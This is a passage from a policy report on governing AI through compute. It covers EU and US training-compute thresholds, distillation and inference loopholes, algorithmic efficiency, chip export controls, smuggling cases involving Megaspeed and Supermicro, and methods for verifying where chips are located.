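DeepSeek-V3 is under both thresholds, although it matched or beat the Llama model on most tasks in DeepSeek's own tests. It has 671 billion parameters, but it divides most of them into "experts" and uses only a few experts for each token. If it used all its parameters for every token, the same calculation would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, well over the EU threshold. Using only a few experts makes a model much cheaper to train and run, so DeepSeek had good commercial reasons for the design and this is hardly evasion, but it shows that a design choice can determine whether a model crosses a fixed threshold.

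Leading developers rarely publish these figures now, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the best models of 2026. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing models, does publish its figures, in the EU's format. It uses a second method, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved (their utilisation). One small stage of the project used 16 chips for 10,674 seconds at an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent:

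16 × 10,674 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.30 ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁰

Training compute for the project's main model, Thomson-1.0-Large, totalled 4.6 × 10²³ floating-point operations, under 5 per cent of the EU threshold. The developers calculated this total using utilisation figures measured on a smaller model. It was 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30 per cent utilisation throughout.

The compute total probably leaves out the original training of the model that Thomson started from, because two stages of further training account for 85 per cent of the total and the remaining 7 × 10²² operations are too few to pre-train a large model. A law has to specify whether such earlier compute counts.

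### What counts in the European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will count training compute. They don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, it must keep tracking compute while it develops the model. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not that safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission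 regards safeguards as part of what the law requires of risky models.

As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
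| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers (a reward model) | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Safety testing | No |

Synthetic data consists of training examples that an AI model has written. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. If the examples are public, the developer need not count any of that compute, because nobody can reliably distinguish published synthetic text from other text online. This exemption is practical, but two identical models could have different compute totals under the law.

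The exemption for experiments covers failed runs whose results the developer throws away. Excluding them makes some sense, because they leave nothing in the finished weights. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes large AI companies using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods. A developer could therefore use far more compute to find a method than in the one run that counts toward the threshold.

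The Commission's list has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, so the general rule would presumably count the compute used to generate them, including the failures. A clearer rule would help, because *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training.

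Continual learning, where the developer keeps training a model on new material, raises Ball and Ramakrishnan's question of when an altered model becomes a new one. The Commission counts everything the original developer does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model. A model that starts at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and receives another 2 × 10²³ every month would therefore reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after ten months, perhaps long after its release.

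As a rough guide, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. The rule is sensible for deciding who must document what is nearly a new model, but it is almost useless for spotting dangerous modifications, such as the very cheap fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

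California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but it is less detailed than the Commission's list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical method to verify reported compute or confirm that developers have disclosed every run. Pistillo and colleagues are right that compute is verifiable in principle, but so far regulators mostly have to trust what companies report.

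### How many models are over each line

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly announced models over the EU threshold by mid-2025, beginning with GPT-4 in 2023. It couldn't rule out that another 22 were also over it. During 2024, developers announced about two models over the threshold each month, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Far fewer had passed the American threshold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

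Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and that more than 200 would do so by the start of 2030. The main trend behind these forecasts, growth in training compute, has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year.

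Where a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores. On models with known totals, this method is typically wrong by a factor of 2.2. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. A regulator could use such estimates to decide which companies to question, but not to determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

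The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so but that it had made no commitment. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that it had postponed work on the criteria for such designations.

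There is also no agreement on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training above a compute threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One of these has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which would stop developers from greatly strengthening a permitted model.

### A first filter

Like Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. They also suggest that a court could treat high training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm, which would not require a fixed threshold.

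The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker wrote one of the best-known critiques, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker considers thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and because thresholds do not account for gains made after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion from the performance of OpenAI's o1-mini.

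Later figures support the critics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Four of the scores appear below with Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Model | Ability score | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | Probably below 10²⁵ |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | Probably below 10²⁵ |
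| Grok 4 | 2.51 | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so the difference between o4-mini and Grok 4 is about one month of progress. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 used at least 50 times as much training compute as o4-mini. A single score doesn't show differences between tasks, and o4-mini was using its highest reasoning setting. Still, the EU's presumption would cover GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o4-mini.

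The "first filter" reply works well for false alarms, because evaluators can examine a large but harmless model and clear it. But they don't examine dangerous models that fall below the threshold. In theory the Commission can designate such models individually, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the compute figure to become the real cut-off because the AI Office lacks the resources to assess every model below it.

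Compute thresholds seem to work better for identifying companies than for identifying individual models. OpenAI built o1-mini and o4-mini, but it also had several models above the EU threshold, so a regulator who used compute to select companies and then examined all their models would have examined both. DeepSeek is an exception, because its V3 model performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B without crossing either threshold.

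### Compute spent after training

A developer or customer can also get better results from a finished model by using more inference compute. A model performs roughly 2N operations to process one token, where N is the number of parameters it uses for that token. DeepSeek-V3 performs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10¹³. If the model works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about 100 times as much compute. One million such answers a day would match the model's training compute in about 15 months, and none of that inference compute would count towards either legal threshold.

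*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a rule of thumb from earlier research that doubling inference compute makes up for halving training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ if it used four times as much inference compute on each task. The first model is below the EU threshold, and the second is at twice the threshold. In a more extreme illustration from Ansari, repeated attempts and longer reasoning reduce the training compute needed from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations.

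Redrafting the threshold to account for the compute a model uses when reasoning would be hard. Caputo points out that the EU's phrase about cumulative compute used for training would have to be read very broadly to cover a model's reasoning. Adding all inference to the total wouldn't help much, because a weak chatbot with 100 million users consumes an enormous amount of compute helping with recipes and homework. The compute used on a single task is a better sign of unusual ability, but it depends on the customer, and the developer doesn't know it when the model goes on sale.

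### Distillation

Distillation weakens the link between compute and risk because the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's total. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ operations. The teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token and generates 1 trillion tokens of examples, which takes 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ operations. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those examples takes another 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The student's legal total is 5.8 × 10²³, which is less than 1 per cent of the teacher's training compute and under 6 per cent of the EU threshold.

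Exempting the teacher model's compute is understandable, because otherwise even a small model on a phone could exceed the threshold by having learned from a large one. But a student model can acquire abilities it would never have gained from its own training compute alone. A company that trains on answers from a rival's model also can't accurately count the compute that produced them, because the rival keeps the model's size secret.

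On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

Accounts differ on how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in July talks. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

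The second view fits the published figures for DeepSeek-V3 better, since distillation doesn't explain how DeepSeek built a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. But those figures don't show how much the company's later models learned from American ones, so they can't settle the argument. If distillation explains most of the progress, American developers could slow their Chinese rivals by screening customers more carefully, which would achieve much less if most of it came from Chinese engineering.

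### The falling compute requirement

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less training compute every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a threefold annual improvement from the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimates, 16-fold or 60-fold a year depending on how it averages the results. It uses the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

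These estimates have very different consequences for an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Annual improvement | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Even at the slowest rate, a new model above the American threshold would be matched within three years by one below the EU threshold. Raising a threshold would keep regulators' workload manageable as more models pass it, but lowering it would keep dangerous abilities covered as they take less compute. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

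Small developers may not benefit from algorithmic progress as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023 to adopting the transformer design and better balancing model size and data. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale, so someone training a tiny model would have gained much less than the headline rates suggest.

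Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless expect "meek" models, which have small budgets, to end up nearly as good as the leaders. They measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, and take the relationship between loss (L) and compute (C) from earlier research:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest shrinks as compute grows, but each further tenfold increase removes less. Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. With these assumptions, the equation gives the following results.

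| Years | Leader's budget compared with the small developer's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | About 340,000 times | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though its budget keeps growing rapidly. With an older estimate of how fast loss falls, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", when governments can concentrate on a few companies. They think that after this period regulators would need much more monitoring capacity, or would have to regulate something else, such as data or algorithms.

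The model assumes that small developers receive the full 2.8-fold gain from algorithms every year, an assumption that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts in doubt. It also assumes that every model is learning to predict the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the model holds for reinforcement learning, where models can learn things that nobody has written down. They add that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in a specific skill such as arithmetic, and that a small advantage may decide a contest, such as one between attackers and defenders of a computer network. In their evidence from real models, the best models within a fixed price range had nearly caught up with the leaders, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive.

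The risk from a $1,000 model depends more on whether it becomes skilled enough to be dangerous than on whether it catches up with the leading models.

### What could be controlled when a model runs

Training thresholds don't account for ability that comes from inference, so Ansari examines what a government could require when a model is used. He assesses 20 mechanisms against the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Commercial products already support fifteen of them. Providers count the tokens each customer uses, often counting reasoning tokens separately. They can also identify the account that made each request, filter outputs, limit how fast a customer sends requests, and suspend a deployment.

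The other five are further off. Ansari estimates that secure hardware is two or three years from being able to certify which model produced an answer. A mathematical proof of the same thing, which would keep the model's weights secret, needs perhaps five to ten years of research. He rates measuring energy use per request as speculative. A second assessor independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari did.

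A government could require providers to check the identity and purpose of any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute on one task, which existing token counts could help measure. This rule would cover some use that a training threshold misses, without affecting ordinary chatbot users. It would also give providers a reason to examine their customers' work more closely, which raises privacy problems that counting training operations does not.

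A mechanism that Ansari rates as available may still be ineffective. Ansari also considers 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as the company running the model or the person using it. Signed records of an agent's actions do best, but they are adequate against only five of the 12. Output filtering is adequate against two. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a government with strong technical skills that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into its weights. Fine-tuning doesn't remove checks on the provider's platform, such as counting tokens or closing accounts, but those checks don't apply to people who run an open-weight model on their own chips.

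## Controlling chips and data centres

To find people who run models on their own chips, a government first has to know who has the chips. Many plans for tracking AI chips borrow from the methods international inspectors have used for decades to track nuclear material.

### How inspectors count plutonium

Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that none of it goes into bombs. Each plant keeps a ledger of what it holds, receives and ships. About once a year the staff measure everything on site. Inspectors compare the results with the ledger, measure a sample of the items themselves, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. They then calculate a balance:

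material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg, ships 160 kg and finds 387 kg at the end, it can't account for 3 kg. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be dust in the pipes or an error in the scales.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month, or three months if the material is in spent reactor fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon. This is hard at very large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, within its margin of error. Inspectors therefore also depend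 on seals and cameras.

A balance also covers only what a country has declared. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes the failure to detect the programme partly to the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities. The agency now also considers a broad range of other information about what a country can do.

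### Chips compared with fissile material

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute. Large amounts of it are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply it, anyone can measure it, and very few companies make the chips. Fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, is the obvious comparison.

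| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radiation, and traces that inspectors can pick up with a swab | Nothing distinctive from one chip; large clusters need big buildings, cooling and a lot of power |
| Counting | By weight, with some error | One by one, by serial number |
| Supply | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under control | 1 to 3 companies at many steps |
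| Reuse | A bomb destroys it | The same chip does one job after another for years |
| Civilian demand | A small number of reactors and laboratories | Nearly every industry |

The supply figures come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The concentration of supply helps governments most before the chips are first sold. Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's chips then pass through server builders and a few big distributors to many small resellers around the world, and no government can follow every transaction.

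The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest on civilian demand. A company that tried to buy plutonium would have to justify it, but an ordinary business such as a bank might buy 5,000 AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, cites Sastry and colleagues for the point that compute has far more harmless uses than fissile material or even DNA synthesis equipment.

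Smuggling is more damaging than it looks from the number of chips, because the chips can be reused. A cluster that finishes one training run can start another the next day. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 export-controlled Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre that physically replaced only about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

### How many chips a frontier run takes

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American laws. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

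chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the cluster would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes use. A site like that needs its own substation and is visible in satellite images. But it looks like any other large data centre, and an observer outside the fence can't tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers.

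The developer could also take longer or divide the work among several sites.

| Arrangement | Chips in total | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| One site, one year | 7,900 | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| Ten sites, 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Ten sites, one year | 7,900 | 790 | 1.1 MW |

A 1.1-megawatt site would not be noticed from its electricity use. But both changes have drawbacks. A year-long run finishes almost nine months later, and by then a rival could match the result with less than half the compute, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress described earlier. Sites that train one model together also have to keep exchanging updates over long-distance links. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on chips on three continents, but that took only about 6 × 10²² operations, or 1/1,700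 of the run above. Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the developments that would undermine his case for governing AI through chips.

Running a finished model is much easier to split across smaller clusters than training one, because each customer's request is independent of the others. Searching for large clusters is therefore a better way to detect training than use.

The number of chips that should concern inspectors also changes as algorithms improve. The IAEA has been able to keep its plutonium threshold at 8 kg because the physics of a bomb stays the same. If algorithms improve threefold a year, work that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in three years.

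Electricity records could at least give officials a list of large sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, plans to make large computing loads register with it. According to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*, in August 2026 NERC split the planned registration between owners and operators and raised the size threshold for each. Registration is meant to keep the grid stable, so it wouldn't reveal what the computers were doing.

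### What governments measure now

Chip controls differ in what somebody measures and in whose word the government has to take for it.

| Control | What somebody measures | Who reports | Exists in December 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Chip performance, destination, buyer and use | The exporter | US licensing | Mandatory tracking after sale |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who rents chips, and how many | The cloud company | Companies' own checks; US licence rule for data centres serving Chinese firms | A general duty to identify customers; outside audits |
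| Reports of large runs | Training compute | The developer | EU notification at 10²⁵ operations | Reports by cloud companies; data-centre usage reports |
| Location verification | Where a chip is | An inspector, the owner or the chip | Some inspections; Nvidia is developing a remote check | Remote checks required by law |
| Monitoring built into chips | Operations performed, or traces of the weights | The chip | Secure hardware in some chips, which nobody uses for this | Metering and records for inspectors |

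### Export licences and China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some slower ones. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

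The first version of this rule, which BIS issued in October 2022, restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia lawfully avoided the restriction by slowing the connection between chips, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS removed the connection speed criterion a year later, and both chips then needed a licence.

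In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on some chips, including Nvidia's H200. It now considers applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, whereas before it expected to refuse them. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, confirmed in December that H200 sales were still possible case by case. Blackwell, the generation after the H200, also needs a licence.

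Licensing by end user depends on lists of companies that can't receive controlled goods without permission. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, which would have made it harder to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. It suspended this change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the change suspended until 10 January 2027.

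Licensing by end use depends on what the buyer will do with the goods, and BIS broadened it substantially in November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's earlier cloud guidance exempted computing capacity as well as software. Much of what people call a loophole was therefore published policy.

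Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

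The threshold of 12 million TPP equals 750 chips at 16,000 TPP each. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below what a frontier training run needs. But in about four months they could perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might send them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights, so American export policy has moved towards controlling chips and away from controlling model weights.

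According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has made an early estimate of the rule's effects, counting $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since it appeared. The firm thinks Chinese developers may now train their models at home and then run them overseas.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it can cut the customer off. It can see that thousands of chips have worked on one job for three months without reading the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, check what developers report about their training runs, and help enforce the rules.

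The US government has tried twice to require this but didn't finish either time. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Biden left office. Biden's 2023 executive order also told companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is 100,000 H100s. The 100-day run needs fewer than a third as many, so a developer could have done it on a cluster that nobody had to report. Officials would then have had to rely on the developer's own report of the run.

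Belfield proposes that data centres send auditors regular, anonymised reports of how customers use their chips. A government could then compare these reports with what developers had declared, and refuse further chips to anyone who broke the rules. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much capacity each cloud company supplies to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective and new to export control. They are less confident in comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business. This check would catch a furniture company that rents 5,000 chips, but an AI start-up could give an innocent explanation for renting almost any number.

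### Megaspeed

The best-known test of customer checks involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed to two House committees on 2 December 2026.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, and that BIS asked for a broad set of Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in October 2025. Yet AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports Teter's testimony that neither the company's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer. The lack of revenue alone proves little, because a new cloud company can't earn much before it has chips to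 rent out. But BIS's guidance lists orders that don't fit the buyer's stated needs as a warning sign, and an exporter that sees a warning sign has a duty to ask questions.

Teter and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, give different accounts of when Huang learned of the halt to Megaspeed sales. Teter said he told Huang "right away". Huang couldn't recall when he learned of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which relays CNBC, while EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) reports that he said he learned much later. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. The next day, Nvidia said it couldn't file its quarterly report on time and disclosed that its board was still investigating.

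The more serious claims are unproven. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that US officials accuse a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Revelations of an affair between Huang and that executive led Congress to look harder at chip sales. According to a headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, Huang's ties to an Alice Huang made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. US investigators are still trying to establish whether chips sold through Singapore reached China at all.

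Whatever the outcome, the case shows the limits of relying on the seller. Nvidia had the best view of the customer but also earned money from each sale. It blocked the sales about five months after BIS made its broad request for records.

### How many chips reach China

Courts have confirmed only a small part of the smuggling. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

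A larger case is awaiting trial. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, along with a sales manager and an outside contractor. They allege that the three men sent servers to customers in China through a buyer in South-East Asia, and that servers worth more than $510 million arrived between late April and mid-May 2025. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro. Teter said that Nvidia had blocked several other prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers.

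Estimates of the total are much higher. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis says its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or a smaller number of newer chips, and would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations.

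If a chip costs about $40,000 including its share of the server, the shipments in the Supermicro indictment amount to about 13,000 chips, just over 1 per cent of the SemiAnalysis total. Either that total is far too high or prosecutors have found very little of what crossed the border. Nobody outside China can count the chips directly, so the wide range in Grunewald and Fist's estimate better reflects what is known. Even the low end of that range would be a third of the number of chips in the 100-day run.

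BIS has few people to look for the rest. The administration asked Congress to give the bureau $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that wouldn't give it all the resources it needs.

### Huawei's substitutes

A country that can't import enough chips can make its own. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is slower than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links 384 of them in its CloudMatrix system, which went on sale in 2025 and can do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system does about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ but needs only a quarter of the power. China has plenty of electricity, so power is less of an obstacle there than the supply of chips.

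Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, which is probably optimistic for Huawei's software, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 37,000 Ascend 910Cs. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. On those figures, China could have trained a few models of this size entirely on its own chips, but the chips used for training would not have been available to serve customers.

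Some of Huawei's capacity also came from abroad. US officials told the think tank CSIS that Huawei had used other companies to obtain more than 2 million pieces of silicon for its chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs, none of which would appear in even a perfect count of Nvidia chips.

Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which loses customers whenever the United States allows sales of better Nvidia chips to China. Supporters of selling Nvidia's H200 there argue that keeping China dependent on American chips preserves some American influence. That argument would be stronger if Huawei could meet Chinese demand, but while it can't, each H200 adds to Chinese developers' compute.

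### Checking where a chip is

Export licences rely on the buyer's promise about where the chips will stay. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but expensive, and would keep them for the riskiest buyers. The Supermicro indictment shows how a visit might fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can detect such replicas by switching the machines on.

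Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector give unpredictable instructions during the call, such as to show a particular rack or hold up a code.

They also propose asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips, within 24 to 48 hours, to an American embassy or trade office. If a share *f* of the chips has gone missing and the inspector asks for *n* of them, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is

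1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an owner has sold 10 per cent of its chips, an inspector who asks to see 29 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. The sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre, so the method works best when a large share has been diverted. It would need a central register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS doesn't have.

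A chip can also help prove where it is. Many advanced chips hold a unique cryptographic key, which they can use to sign a reply to a message from a server at a known place. A signal in fibre-optic cable travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away, which would rule out China.

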